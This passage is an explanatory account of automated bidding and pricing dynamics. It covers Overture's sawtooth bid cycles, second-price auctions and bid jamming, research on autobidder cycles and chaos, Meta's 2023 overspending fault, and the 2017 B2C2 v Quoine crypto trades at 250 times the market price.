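After A's second drop, B returns to $0.06 and the climb starts again. This is an inverted Edgeworth cycle. Each advertiser changes its bid 28 times per cycle, so a cycle would last almost five days with a tool that could make only six changes a day, and 28 hours with 24 changes a day.

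The lower of the two advertisers' maximum bids ended the climb, so B's maximum of $0.80 had no effect. Unlike the sellers of the $23.7 million textbook, advertisers had to enter a maximum to use the program, and they had good reason to choose a realistic one because they paid for every click. The climb was also slow and linear, because each program added a cent to its rival's bid instead of multiplying it.

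Still, the cycle was wasteful. B valued first place more but held it only about half the time, and A's program paid far too much when bids were near their peak. At $0.59 a click, A made one cent on each click in first place. It would have made 55 cents a click in second place at the minimum bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky cite an industry estimate that an ad in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first. By that estimate, A would earn more in second place whenever first place cost more than about 17 cents a click.

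In Zhang and Feng's model, from *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (2011), bidders take the value of second place into account, so they stop raising their bids before reaching their full value per click. The advertiser with the higher value raises its bid in small steps at first, then jumps to the highest bid its rival would make for first place. The rival drops back to the minimum bid, the leader lowers its bid too, and the cycle repeats.

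### The sawtooth in Overture's records

Yahoo, which bought Overture in 2003, gave Edelman and Ostrovsky the times and amounts of all bids in 1,000 top keyword markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003. The data contain 18,634,347 bids by 10,475 bidders, an average of about 51 bids a day for each keyword (Edelman 2006, *Bidding for Sponsored Link Advertisements at Internet Search Engines*).

Edelman reproduces part of the log for one keyword, identified in the data only as number 24. At 6:30 a.m. on 17 June 2002, four advertisers were bidding between $5.91 and $5.96. They kept outbidding each other all day, and by 11:45 p.m. the top bid had reached $10.02, an average rise of about 24 cents an hour. Then one of them dropped to $5.12, and another immediately dropped to $5.13.

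The paper's main illustration is a chart of the top bids on the same keyword from 12:15 a.m. to 2:15 p.m. on 18 July 2002. The bids rise gradually until they reach one advertiser's maximum. That advertiser's program can no longer win first place, so it cuts its bid to one cent above the third-place bidder's. Its rival drops to one cent above that, and both start climbing again. The repeated climbs and falls look like the teeth of a saw. A second chart shows the pattern continuing for a week, with some irregular gaps between peaks. Edelman and Ostrovsky found sawtooth bidding on most keywords and at most times in the data.

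In the two-advertiser example the bids fall to five cents, but on keyword 24 in June they fell only to about $5, presumably because a third bidder was bidding $5.11 and so set the bottom of each cycle.

Edelman and Ostrovsky attribute much of the pattern to Overture's own autobidder and mention outside tools only as a possibility. Outside tools seem the more likely cause, because the climb to $10.02 happened more than a week before Overture's Auto Bidding was available. One bidder in the log also changed its bid three times within about 15 minutes, so it did not keep to the limits that forum users described.

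Auto Bidding also seems to have worked differently from the program in the paper. *Overture Says Forget CPC, What's Your ROI?*, a ClickZ column written a few weeks after Auto Bidding launched, explains that an advertiser would pay one cent more than the maximum bid of the advertiser ranked below. Overture knew both maximums, so it could calculate the result of a bidding war without the bids having to climb.

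On the day Auto Bidding appeared, an advertiser described a possible problem in *I think there is a flaw in Overture's AutoBid Tool Logic* (damageinc, 2002). The example had two advertisers with maximum bids of $1.00 and $0.99 above a third who bid $0.05. The advertiser worried that either the top two bids would climb to a dollar and fall to six cents forever, or the leader would pay $1.00 while the runner-up paid $0.06. Overture confirmed by telephone that the leader would pay $1.00.

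If that is right, two advertisers who both used Auto Bidding could not have produced a sawtooth. But Auto Bidding was optional, and advertisers could still enter fixed bids and let outside software change them. Some of these tools could also change an Auto Bidding maximum throughout the day. Since the sawtooth lasted into 2003, many advertisers probably used such software.

### Why the cycle halves the price of a single ad

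A cycle keeps the price below its peak most of the time, which costs the search engine money. Edelman and Ostrovsky show this with a single ad slot and two advertisers. Call the lower of their two values *v* and the minimum bid *m*. The price climbs in equal steps from *m* to *v*, and the calculation assumes that it spends the same time at each step. The lowest and highest prices add up to *m* + *v*, and so do the second-lowest and second-highest, and so on inwards. The average price is therefore

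(*v* + *m*) / 2.

In a second-price auction with one slot, an advertiser's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid its full value. The advertiser with the higher value wins and pays the other's bid, *v*.

With the values from the earlier example, the first-price auction earns an average of 32.5 cents a click and the second-price auction earns 60 cents. The first-price auction earns less whenever the minimum bid is below *v*, and with a very low minimum it earns about half as much.

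The second-price auction has a much smaller advantage over the sawtooth when there are two slots, because the lower bidder still buys clicks. Edelman and Ostrovsky's 2005 draft of *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* considers two slots that get equally many clicks. If both advertisers bid their full values in a second-price auction, one pays *v* and the other pays *m*. The average price per click is (*v* + *m*) / 2, the same as in the sawtooth. If second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as first, the second-price auction earns about 36 cents a click in the example, and the sawtooth about 33.

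### What Overture might have earned

To estimate the loss in practice, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with what it would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. A VCG auction charges each advertiser the value that others lose because of its presence, and each advertiser's best strategy is to bid its full value, even when there are several slots.

In the two-slot example, B takes first place. B pays the five-cent minimum for the 77.7% of its clicks that it would still have had in second place. It pays A's value of 60 cents for each of the other 22.3%, which A loses by coming second. B's average price is about 17 cents a click. A pays five cents a click in second place, so the search engine earns about 12 cents a click overall, compared with 33 cents from the sawtooth. A truthful auction can therefore earn much less when there are few bidders. With more competition,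 other advertisers' values replace the five-cent minimum in the calculation, and payments rise.

The estimates for Overture follow the same pattern. The table shows VCG revenue divided by actual revenue, so a figure above 1 means the truthful VCG auction would have earned more. Popular keywords are those with at least ten bidders on average.

| | All keywords | Popular keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.36 | 0.95 |
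| Median | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Average by keyword | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| Average by click | 0.76 | 1.09 |

Edelman and Ostrovsky emphasize the popular keywords, on which Overture would have earned about 7% more with the truthful auction. They argue that these are the better guide because valuable keywords attract more bidders over time. But across all 1,000 keywords the average ratio was 0.66, and the truthful auction would have earned less on at least nine in ten. The data therefore don't show that the sawtooth cost Overture money overall. Compared with the truthful auction, Overture may have lost revenue on its busiest keywords and gained on the rest.

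All these figures depend on guesses about what a click was worth to each advertiser. Edelman and Ostrovsky used the advertiser's highest bid each week as their guess. Advertisers presumably don't bid more than a click is worth, but they may bid less, so the researchers treat their revenue estimates as minimums. They also had no data on clicks, so they assumed that clicks fell off with position at the same rate for every keyword.

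The figures for Overture's revenue are also somewhat doubtful. According to a footnote, they were computed by charging each advertiser one cent more than the next bid, which was the Auto Bidding rule. If that rule was applied to the actual auctions, the figures leave out whatever advertisers with fixed bids overpaid, as GMAC did, and the true ratios would be lower.

The 2005 draft had estimated that Overture would have earned over 14% more in a simple second-price auction than it did with the sawtooth, or more than $400 million a year at the search engine's 2005 revenue. The estimate assumed that advertisers would bid their full values in such an auction, though the draft notes that they might not.

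### How second-price rules changed the incentive

Google had already changed how it priced its own ads. According to *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005), its AdWords Select system, introduced in February 2002, automatically charged an advertiser just enough to stay above the next advertiser. Yahoo later adopted a similar system. Auto Bidding was a step toward this kind of pricing, and *Price Cycles in Online Advertising Auctions* (Zhang and Feng, 2005) considers the option effectively a second-price auction inside a first-price one.

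Edelman and colleagues illustrate bidding under first-price rules with three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the other slot gets 100. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to secure a slot, the $10 advertiser bids $2.02, and the two keep outbidding each other. The faster program has an advantage, so advertisers spend money on speed.

Under second-price rules, all three advertisers can bid their full values. The $10 advertiser pays $4 a click, ignoring the extra cent, and makes $1,200 an hour. Cutting its bid would lower its price only if it fell to second place, where it could make $800. The $4 advertiser would have to pay $10 a click to move up. Neither has a reason to change its bid, and a faster program would not help.

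Bids don't always settle this easily. In an example from Edelman's slides, an advertiser values a click at $10 and its rivals bid $8 and $5. First place gets 100 clicks and second gets 80. If the advertiser bids $10, it comes first, pays $8 a click and makes a profit of $200, but if it bids $6, it comes second, pays $5 a click and makes $400.

Second-price rules also let the advertiser in second place raise the leader's price at almost no cost to itself, a tactic advertisers called bid jamming. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bid Jamming* (2005) describes an advertiser who bids $25 when the next bid is $5, and so pays $5.01. A newcomer who then bids $24.99 raises the leader's price to $25.00 but pays only $5.01 for second place.

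Advertisers discovered this within days of Auto Bidding's launch. In a reply to damageinc, a user called WebGuerrilla described often being in bidding wars that reached $15 a click by the end of the day. Under the new system, a large competitor set its maximum at $15.00 and WebGuerrilla's company set its own at $14.99. WebGuerrilla's company stayed in second place all day for half its previous average price. Another user pointed out that this would work only until somebody else bid $14.98.

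Others disliked the change because bids no longer fell. A user called lgn explained that after a bidding war the top advertisers used to drop their bids together. Under Auto Bidding, an advertiser in third place could leave its maximum bid high and pay little, which kept the price high for the advertisers above it. Lgn urged advertisers to switch Auto Bidding off and encourage their competitors to do the same. The complaint fits the one-slot calculation, in which falling bids keep the average price down.

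Jamming became common enough to show up in auction data. Ganchev, Kulesza, Tan and colleagues (2007) compared real search auctions with models in which advertisers bid randomly and independently. The real auctions contained significantly more jamming than the models predicted, and the models fitted much better once the researchers removed the jamming bids.

### Cycles under second-price rules

A jammed leader may have a reason to lower its bid, which can start a new cycle. Suppose the leader values a click at $1.00 and a rival's jamming makes it pay 60 cents. With 100 clicks in first place, it makes $40. If it drops to second place and pays five cents for each of 78 clicks, it makes $74.10. The former leader can then raise the price the rival pays for first place, which gives the rival a reason to change its bid too.

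In Zhang and Feng's model, two advertisers outbid each other from the minimum bid until the one that values clicks less can't afford to go higher. That advertiser then stays one cent below the leader to keep the leader's costs up. If the leader values clicks only slightly more than its rival, the leader drops to the minimum and the climb restarts. If it values them much more, it stays in first place and pays the high price. Zhang and Feng assume that an advertiser will harm a competitor whenever doing so costs nothing, and they note that other outcomes are possible, including stable ones.

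Edelman and Ostrovsky looked for signs of cycling in 2005, when they could no longer see the bids. From 23 March to 4 April they recorded the top ad for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. The median time an ad stayed in first place was 14 minutes on both search engines, far too short to be explained by changes in what a click was worth.

On Yahoo, two sites with information about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, replaced each other in first place 14 times in three hours, and neither stayed there for more than 21 minutes. On Google, StudyForKneePain.com held first place for "arthritis" for hours at a time. Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, took first place seven times, but each time StudyForKneePain.com had it back by the next check. Edelman and Ostrovsky suspect that StudyForKneePain.com used a fast program and Kaiser used a slow one or bid by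 hand.

The 14-minute median makes the auctions look less stable than they were, because a keyword whose leader changes constantly contributes many more periods than one whose leader stays. Travelocity held first place for "car rent" on Yahoo for the entire 12 days, which counted as a single period. Seven of the ten keywords had a median of 21 minutes or less on Google, but only three did on Yahoo.

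The cause of the changes is also uncertain. Google ranked ads by their bids and by how often people clicked on them, so an ad could lose first place without anyone changing a bid. Yahoo ranked ads only by bids, but Zhang and Feng's 2005 paper still described its auction as first-price with Auto Bidding as an option. Yahoo's results are therefore clearer evidence of cycling, but Google's are more relevant to second-price rules.

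Zhang and Feng later found cycles in records of the bids themselves. Their data covered one keyword at Overture, with 1,800 bid changes by 49 advertisers during 2002, and one at the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used second-price rules, from April to July 2009. They used a statistical model to classify each bid as part of a climb or a fall. A typical climb lasted about 17 bids at Overture and about seven at Baidu. A fall usually took a single bid at both.

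They estimated that a full cycle lasted about 29 hours at Overture and 7.8 hours at Baidu, using the median time between bids, which leaves out the effect of long quiet periods. Using the average time instead gives about three and a half days at Overture and 28 hours at Baidu. One keyword from each company is too little to show how common cycling was, although Edelman and Ostrovsky's data suggest it was widespread at Overture.

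People may have made some of these bids by hand. Zhang and Feng expected autobidders to check a keyword at fixed intervals, such as every ten minutes, which would make the gaps between bids multiples of a constant. They found no such regularity at either company. They add that an autobidder only carries out a strategy an advertiser has chosen. The same cycle can therefore arise without software, although a program can continue it overnight.

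## Whether automated bidding in today's ad auctions settles down

Overture's advertisers bid on one keyword at a time, and their programs produced a sawtooth pattern in their bids by repeatedly bidding one cent more than a rival's visible bid. Today an advertiser usually gives the ad platform a budget or a target return, and the platform's software works out the bids. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) describes the platform as running a proxy bidder for each advertiser. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* notes that some advertisers instead use autobidders from outside companies.

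### How one advertiser's multiplier changes another's costs

The software estimates what each ad is worth to the advertiser and bids that value times a single number, the multiplier. Suppose an advertiser will pay $20 per sale on average, and the software predicts that one click in ten leads to a sale. A click is then worth $2, and a multiplier of 1.5 produces a bid of $3.

If the advertiser sets only a budget, the multiplier stays between 0 and 1. The software lowers it when the budget would otherwise run out too early, a method known as pacing.

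With a target return, the multiplier is usually above 1, because the target applies to the average across ads. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an advertiser that bids its plain values wins two ads worth 8 in total and pays 7. A third ad is worth 7 and costs 8. By bidding 7/6 of each ad's value, the advertiser wins all three, paying 15 for ads worth 15. It loses money on the third ad but still meets its target.

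The software raises the multiplier when the advertiser is doing better than its target and lowers it when the advertiser is doing worse:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step × (value of ads won − amount paid).

Paes Leme and colleagues study a continuous version of this rule. The table shows the rule applied in separate rounds, with a step of 0.5, to two advertisers, A and B, in the paper's smallest market. Ad 1 is worth $2 to A and $1 to B, ad 2 is worth $1 to A and $2 to B, and the winner of each ad pays the other's bid.

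| | A's multiplier | B's multiplier | A pays for ad 1 | B pays for ad 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.20 | 1.90 | $1.90 | $2.20 |
| After round 1 | 2.25 | 1.80 | $1.80 | $2.25 |
| After round 2 | 2.35 | 1.68 | $1.68 | $2.35 |

At the start, A pays 10 cents less than ad 1 is worth, so A's multiplier rises by 0.05. B pays 20 cents more than ad 2 is worth, so B's multiplier falls by 0.10. B's lower bid makes ad 1 cheaper for A, and A's higher bid makes ad 2 more expensive for B, so both multipliers change by more in the second round. Two rounds later, A outbids B for both ads.

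This loop reinforces itself, but prices don't rise indefinitely. Once A wins both ads, its software stops raising the multiplier when their total price exceeds their value. If the steps are small enough, B's multiplier ends at 1 and A's at 2 or above. A then pays $3 for two ads worth $3, and B gets nothing. If B had started ahead, it would have won both. If they had started exactly level, each would have ended up paying $2 for the ad it preferred. The same market can therefore settle in several different states, and a small early lead determines which one it reaches.

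### Markets that never settle

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two such advertisers always settle, provided their multipliers don't grow without limit. The proof assumes a market with very many small ads, the same ads on offer in every period, targets that never change, and software that predicts values and prices perfectly.

The bid multipliers of three advertisers, A, B and C, can cycle forever when A's bids set the price B pays, B's set the price C pays, and C's set the price A pays. If A raises its multiplier, B's costs rise and B cuts its own. C's costs then fall, so C raises its multiplier, which makes A's ads more expensive and forces A to cut. In simulations, the three multipliers fell into the same repeating cycle from different starting points.

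With four advertisers in the ring, A's increase feeds back and leads A to increase further. The market then locks into one of two states, in which alternate advertisers around the ring have high multipliers. With five advertisers, the market cycles again. Nine advertisers in three linked rings produced quasi-periodic motion, which combines two rhythms that never line up, so the pattern never exactly repeats.

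Paes Leme and colleagues also showed how to arrange autobidders to act as logic gates. Working out whether a market has a stable state can therefore be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle.

However, a cycle doesn't necessarily cost an advertiser much. The update rule raises or lowers the multiplier in proportion to how far the advertiser is ahead of or behind its target, so the overpayments and savings cancel out by the time the multiplier returns to its starting value. An advertiser that checks only its monthly average might see nothing wrong.

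Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, found behavior that is harder still to predict. One of the rules they studied changes the multiplier by a percentage in separate rounds:

new multiplier = old multiplier × e^(step × (value of ads won − amount paid)).

Suppose A and B in the two-ad market both start with a multiplier of 1 and use a step of about 1.10. Each pays $1 for an ad worth $2, so both multipliers triple to 3. Each then pays $3 for the same ad, so both multipliers drop back to 1. This cycle repeats forever, and each bidder pays $2 on average. With a step below 1, both multipliers settle at 2. With a step above about 1.61, the multipliers can become chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in their starting values eventually changes all their later values.

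This chaos disappears if the software keeps every multiplier at or above 1, but the two-round cycle remains. The limit is sensible because a target-return bidder gains nothing by bidding less than an ad's value.

Anagnostides and colleagues also showed that chaos doesn't depend on large steps. They proved that continuously adjusting autobidders can approximate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior, as closely as desired, and their simulations of this were also chaotic. But they had to design a market for this purpose. In the two-ad market, average revenue was the same with or without chaos, while in another example chaos greatly reduced both the platform's revenue and the value advertisers received.

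### When bids converge

The auction's payment rule strongly affects whether bidding settles down. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that under first-price rules, every target-return multiplier in their model moves to 1 in any market. A winner pays its own bid, so a rival can't raise its price, and bidding above an ad's value always breaks the target. When they simulated mixtures of first-price and second-price rules in one cycling market, the cycle died out once the winner's own bid made up about 15% of the price. However, using the same multiplier for every ad may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, so advertisers might choose software that behaves differently.

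Budget pacing can also cycle under second-price rules. Balseiro and Gur published a convergence proof in 2019, but *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) called two of its assumptions "unlikely to hold in practice". In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) offer a condition with a clearer economic meaning: bids converge if each advertiser's spending always depends more on its own multiplier than on all its rivals' multipliers combined.

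An advertiser that wins by a wide margin fails this test. Suppose A bids $5 for every ad and B bids $1. If B raises its bid to $1.10, A's spending rises by 10%. A can cut its bid to $2 without saving anything, because B's bid still sets the price. A saves money only when its bid is low enough to start losing ads, so a small change by B can force a much larger one by A. If their bids were close, B's increase would take some ads from A, which would offset the higher prices, and a small cut would bring A back within its budget.

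In one of Afiouni and Kroer's models, where what each ad is worth varies randomly by a moderate amount, bids converge as long as no advertiser can ever win 86.6% or more of any type of ad. They suggest that close competition may explain why pacing works well in practice. The model assumes fixed spending targets and a market that doesn't change. Bids may still converge in a market that doesn't meet the 86.6% condition.

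How quickly a bidding program adjusts matters in practice as well as in theory. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) compared several pacing programs for small campaigns with one already in commercial use. Programs that reacted strongly reached their spending target sooner but risked oscillating around it. A slower version reduced pacing errors by 13% and the volatility of its control setting by 54%. A program can cause these swings by overcorrecting its own spending, even if no rival reacts.

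Even if bids never settle, the market doesn't necessarily work badly. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a common form of pacing achieves at least half the best possible total value, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget. The guarantee still allows up to half of that value to be lost.

### Meta's overspending in April 2023

On 23 April 2023, many advertisers on Facebook and Instagram found that Meta had far overspent their budgets. Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s* (2023) reports that some accounts spent up to four times their daily budget within hours, and their average cost per new customer nearly tripled.

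MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* reports that the Meta glitch concentrated ads in the morning instead of spreading them over the day. In data on 3,000 advertisers from the analytics company Varos, about 36% paid at least double the normal price per thousand views, and another third saw significant increases. Silicon Republic reported that about 2,300 American shops sampled by Triple Whale spent 147% more than on a typical Sunday.

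Meta said in a statement posted in an advertisers' group that the problem started at 1 a.m. Pacific time. Its status page marked the problem as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern time, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*. By those times, the problem lasted 15 hours and 40 minutes. AdExchanger gave the time as midnight, though it later wrote that the money had been spent in only a few hours.

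The evidence points more strongly to a fault at Meta than to a loop between advertisers, although Varos's chief executive, Yarden Shaked, called the episode a "bidding war for nothing". Pushing everyone's spending into the same hours raises prices even if no program reacts to another. Gizmodo also reported charges beyond the limits advertisers had set, and competition can't push spending past a working budget cap. Meta called the problem a "technical issue" and later blamed an automated system.

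Feedback may have made the price increases worse. Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023) reproduces answers from Meta saying the problem was more likely to affect campaigns that aimed for results such as sales on the advertiser's site or a return on ad spending. Software for such campaigns would normally adjust its bids as costs change. But the published data cover spending and prices, not individual bids, so they can't show whether this happened.

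According to MediaPost, some large brands overspent by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some small ones by as much as tens of thousands. AdExchanger thought the total was at least tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions. On 2 May, Meta said that some accounts would receive compensation. The first refunds arrived on 12 May, but many smaller advertisers complained that the process was slower for them, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. Bloomberg, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads*, found that the amounts were inconsistent, with no clear reason why some businesses got more than others.

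There appears to be no established public case of a runaway loop between independent advertisers' autobidders in today's ad auctions. The research shows that cycles are possible, but not how often they happen.

### What limits escalation, and who can see it

An autobidder has a limit on escalation that the sellers of the $23.7 million textbook lacked, because its rule takes account of what its owner pays. If every advertiser in a second-price auction uses budget pacing, no bid exceeds the bidder's own value for the ad, so no winner pays more than that value. A target-return bidder can exceed its value on a single ad, but only while savings on other ads make up for it. A maximum bid per click adds a fixed limit, and a working budget cap limits the total loss even if the bids keep cycling.

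A platform that runs the bidding software for all its advertisers can slow down their adjustments and see whether several multipliers are moving in a cycle. Afiouni and Kroer suggest that platforms could use the two highest bids in each auction to find the parts of their market where pacing might become unstable. When advertisers use outside autobidders, the platform sees the bids but not necessarily the rules behind them. But central control also means that one error can affect thousands of advertisers at once, as Meta's fault showed.

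Advertisers have much less information. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) notes that advertisers judge their results over many auctions, while the platform has access to all the data. An advertiser whose costs rise can't easily tell whether demand has increased, a rival's software has reacted to its bids, or the platform has made a mistake. Varos and Triple Whale could detect Meta's fault by combining many advertisers' records of spending and prices. To identify a loop, they would also need the sequence of bids from more than one advertiser, which Edelman and Ostrovsky had for Overture.

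## Crypto trades at 250 times the market price, 2017

Late on 19 April 2017, a cryptocurrency company's software sold 309 ether on a Singapore exchange for about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Programs placed the orders on both sides, and nobody knew about the trades until they were complete. In a dispute with another cryptocurrency company, the programmer had to explain the software in court. The record therefore shows both the orders and the rules behind them, which outsiders can rarely see when an automated trade goes wrong.

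The exchange belonged to Quoine, a Singapore company. The seller was B2C2, an English market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. Most of what follows comes from the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains more fully how the exchange calculated its borrowers' losses.

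### Six days without new quotes

Quoine was also a market maker on its own exchange. Its Quoter Program read prices from four other exchanges and used them to place orders. Mario Gomez Lozada, Quoine's chief technology officer, estimated that Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on the platform.

On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems for security reasons but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. This should have set off an alert, but alerts of that kind were switched off. Quoine did not discover the fault until after the trades of 19 April.

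Customers could still trade because older orders from Quoine and others remained in the order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers. Few people were trading the pair, so those orders took six days to run down. By the evening of 19 April, the book was what Lozada called "abnormally thin." B2C2 had not noticed either; it traded on 15 exchanges, and this was one of its smaller markets.

### Forced liquidation in a thin market

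Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine, with the assets in their accounts as collateral. If a borrower's collateral fell below a set percentage of the loan, the exchange's software automatically bought enough ether to repay the loan, a process known as forced liquidation.

The software checked each loan by simulating buying back the borrowed ether from the offers then in the order book. Suppose a borrower owes 100 ether and the market price is 0.04 bitcoin. If at least 100 ether are on offer at that price, buying it back costs 4 bitcoin. If only 50 ether are on offer at 0.04 and the next 50 cost 1 bitcoin each, it costs 52 bitcoin. The borrower then appears to have lost 48 bitcoin, even if the price of ether on other exchanges has not changed.

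Pulsar's liquidation began at 11:31 p.m. GMT. The exchange used market orders, which accept the best available price, however bad. It bought the first ether at 0.03949 bitcoin and paid slowly rising prices up to 0.04233, where Quoine's last old order ran out. Some of the orders it filled were Pulsar's own. The next offers, from other traders, ranged from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, concluded that other traders' programs were raising their prices because the market was thin, but could not determine exactly why.

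At 11:52 p.m., B2C2's software offered ether at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin. No cheaper offers were left, so the exchange accepted these to complete Pulsar's liquidation. Tomita's liquidation followed at 11:53.

A court summary from March 2018 said that B2C2's prices triggered the liquidations. After hearing the evidence, Thorley found that they had not, because both borrowers' collateral had already fallen short. The recorded times clearly support him on Pulsar. They are less conclusive for Tomita, whose liquidation came a minute after B2C2's offers appeared, so the exchange's simulation could have taken those offers into account. But Pulsar's liquidation had already used up the cheap offers, and that alone might have made Tomita's loan look unsafe. One forced liquidation can lead to another because each thins the order book used to assess the next borrower.

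### B2C2's preset price

B2C2's co-founder Maxime Boonen wrote almost all of its trading software. The software ran day and night, but the two founders monitored its trades only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. GMT. It normally read the 20 best prices on each side of the order book, ignored very small orders, and aimed to offer a price slightly better than the best available. It then put its own price through a series of rules, each of which needed a result from the one before.

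With an empty order book, the first rule would have had no orders to work from. Boonen could have made the program stop, but he wanted it to run continuously without human oversight, so he had it always add artificial prices to its own copy of the order book. For ether, these "deep prices" were 10 bitcoin for selling and 0.00001 for buying. In a normal market, other traders' better offers came first and nobody traded at the preset prices. The software presumably arrived at its offer of 9.99999 by slightly undercutting its own preset price.

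Bordeebook's later price of $956.98 for the textbook was probably a similar fallback. A bookseller could leave a book listed at such a price for years without a sale, but B2C2's fallback price appeared in a market where another program had to buy and had no price limit.

Boonen had first set the fallback close to infinity and later to a number equivalent to about 50 bitcoin per ether, each time using the same number for every currency pair B2C2 traded. In June 2016 he gave each pair its own fallback and chose 10 bitcoin per ether. He testified that the fallback was also meant to protect B2C2 if the real market price moved past it or another part of the software failed, and 50 was too high to be much use for that. He also wanted a price that the exchange would not reject but that was favorable enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

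Quoine's expert witness, Vikram Kapoor, argued that parts of the design went beyond self-protection. When he simulated an empty order book, the software sent the preset sell order but held back the preset buy order, which was worth $2.43, below the $20 minimum. The software limited large sell orders, but it measured their size by valuing each ether at B2C2's own benchmark of $50. This limit kept B2C2 from selling too much ether but did not restrict how much a buyer could overpay.

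When the order book emptied, B2C2's software was temporarily not offering ether on Quoine's exchange because of how much it had recently sold on other exchanges. This helps explain why 21 minutes passed between the start of Pulsar's liquidation and B2C2's sell orders.

### 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether

| | Ether sold | Bitcoin per ether | Bitcoin received |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the earlier market rate | 309.2518 | about 0.04 | about 12.4 |
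| At B2C2's preset price | 309.2518 | 9.99999 or 10 | 3,092.517116 |

B2C2 received about 3,080 bitcoin more than the ether it sold was worth. Its software used benchmarks of $50 for an ether and $1,200 for a bitcoin. At those values, it sold about $15,500 worth of ether for $3.7 million worth of bitcoin. The number of trades is seven in the trial judgment and 13 in the appeal judgment, but the totals are the same.

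Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account to pay its share, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000. The exchange did not check whether a borrower could afford a forced purchase, so it credited B2C2 with bitcoin that Pulsar did not have and left Pulsar with a negative balance. Lozada admitted that this was a flaw in the system's design.

At the earlier rate, Pulsar's 13.5 bitcoin would have bought about 338 ether, more than B2C2 sold to both borrowers together. That fits the testimony of Pulsar's co-founder, Tseung Wai Kit, that Pulsar had borrowed too little to be at risk of liquidation.

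### A chain of programs instead of a price spiral

B2C2's selling price jumped straight to a figure that Boonen had entered ten months earlier, whereas the textbook's price climbed round by round. B2C2's price would not have kept rising even if the programs had kept reacting to each other. If Boonen had left the preset at 50 and the exchange had accepted it, the same ether would have cost about 15,463 bitcoin.

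The Quoter Program could not log in, so it stopped placing orders, and customers gradually used up the old ones. The exchange's software then flagged two loans as unsafe and bought whatever ether was on offer. Those purchases emptied the order book that B2C2's software was reading, so B2C2's software posted its preset price, and the exchange accepted it. Every program except the Quoter Program ran as its designer had programmed it.

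The case still resembles a pricing loop because the programs had separate owners and reacted to each other's output, and nobody was watching them together. However, these trades were completed and moved money between accounts, whereas nobody bought the $23.7 million textbook.

### The missing checks

Thorley listed seven steps that Quoine had failed to take. The table adds what each would probably have changed.

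| Missing step | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Update the Quoter Program's login details | Quoine keeps placing orders and the order book stays full |
| Send an alert when the program fails | Quoine has up to six days to repair it |
| Stop trading when the order book is empty | The liquidations pause before reaching B2C2's price |
| Reject orders at abnormal prices | B2C2's offers never enter the order book |
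| Limit forced purchases to a price range | The exchange refuses to pay 10 bitcoin |
| Check the borrower's balance | Pulsar spends no more than its 13.5 bitcoin |
| Reserve the right to reverse abnormal trades | Quoine can lawfully cancel the trades the next day |

The balance check would have prevented most of the windfall but would have done little to protect Pulsar. Its whole balance would have bought less than 1.4 ether at 10 bitcoin each, and it would still have owed the rest of its loan. A price limit on forced purchases would have protected Pulsar better.

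Lozada conceded that Quoine could have taken many of these steps. Quoine added a clause on abnormal trades to its terms in September 2017. B2C2 could also have limited how much bitcoin its software accepted for a sale, but Thorley noted that this would have protected the borrowers at B2C2's expense.

### The next morning

B2C2 emailed Quoine at 6:15 a.m. on 20 April with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Boonen testified that the trades had surprised him and that he had considered errors in his own software and on the exchange. Lozada also learned of the trades that morning. He decided to cancel them, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, and Quoine reversed the transfers the same day.

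By then B2C2's software had begun to hedge, making offsetting trades to reduce its risk. It had sold slightly under a third of the proceeds, about 1,000 bitcoin, on nine other exchanges, and Quoine's reversal could not undo those sales. B2C2 sued in May 2017, claiming that Quoine had broken its contract and taken assets it held on trust for B2C2.

### Quoine's terms and the trust claim

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. Quoine argued that this applied only to customers, but the Singapore International Commercial Court ruled in March 2019 that the exchange was bound too.

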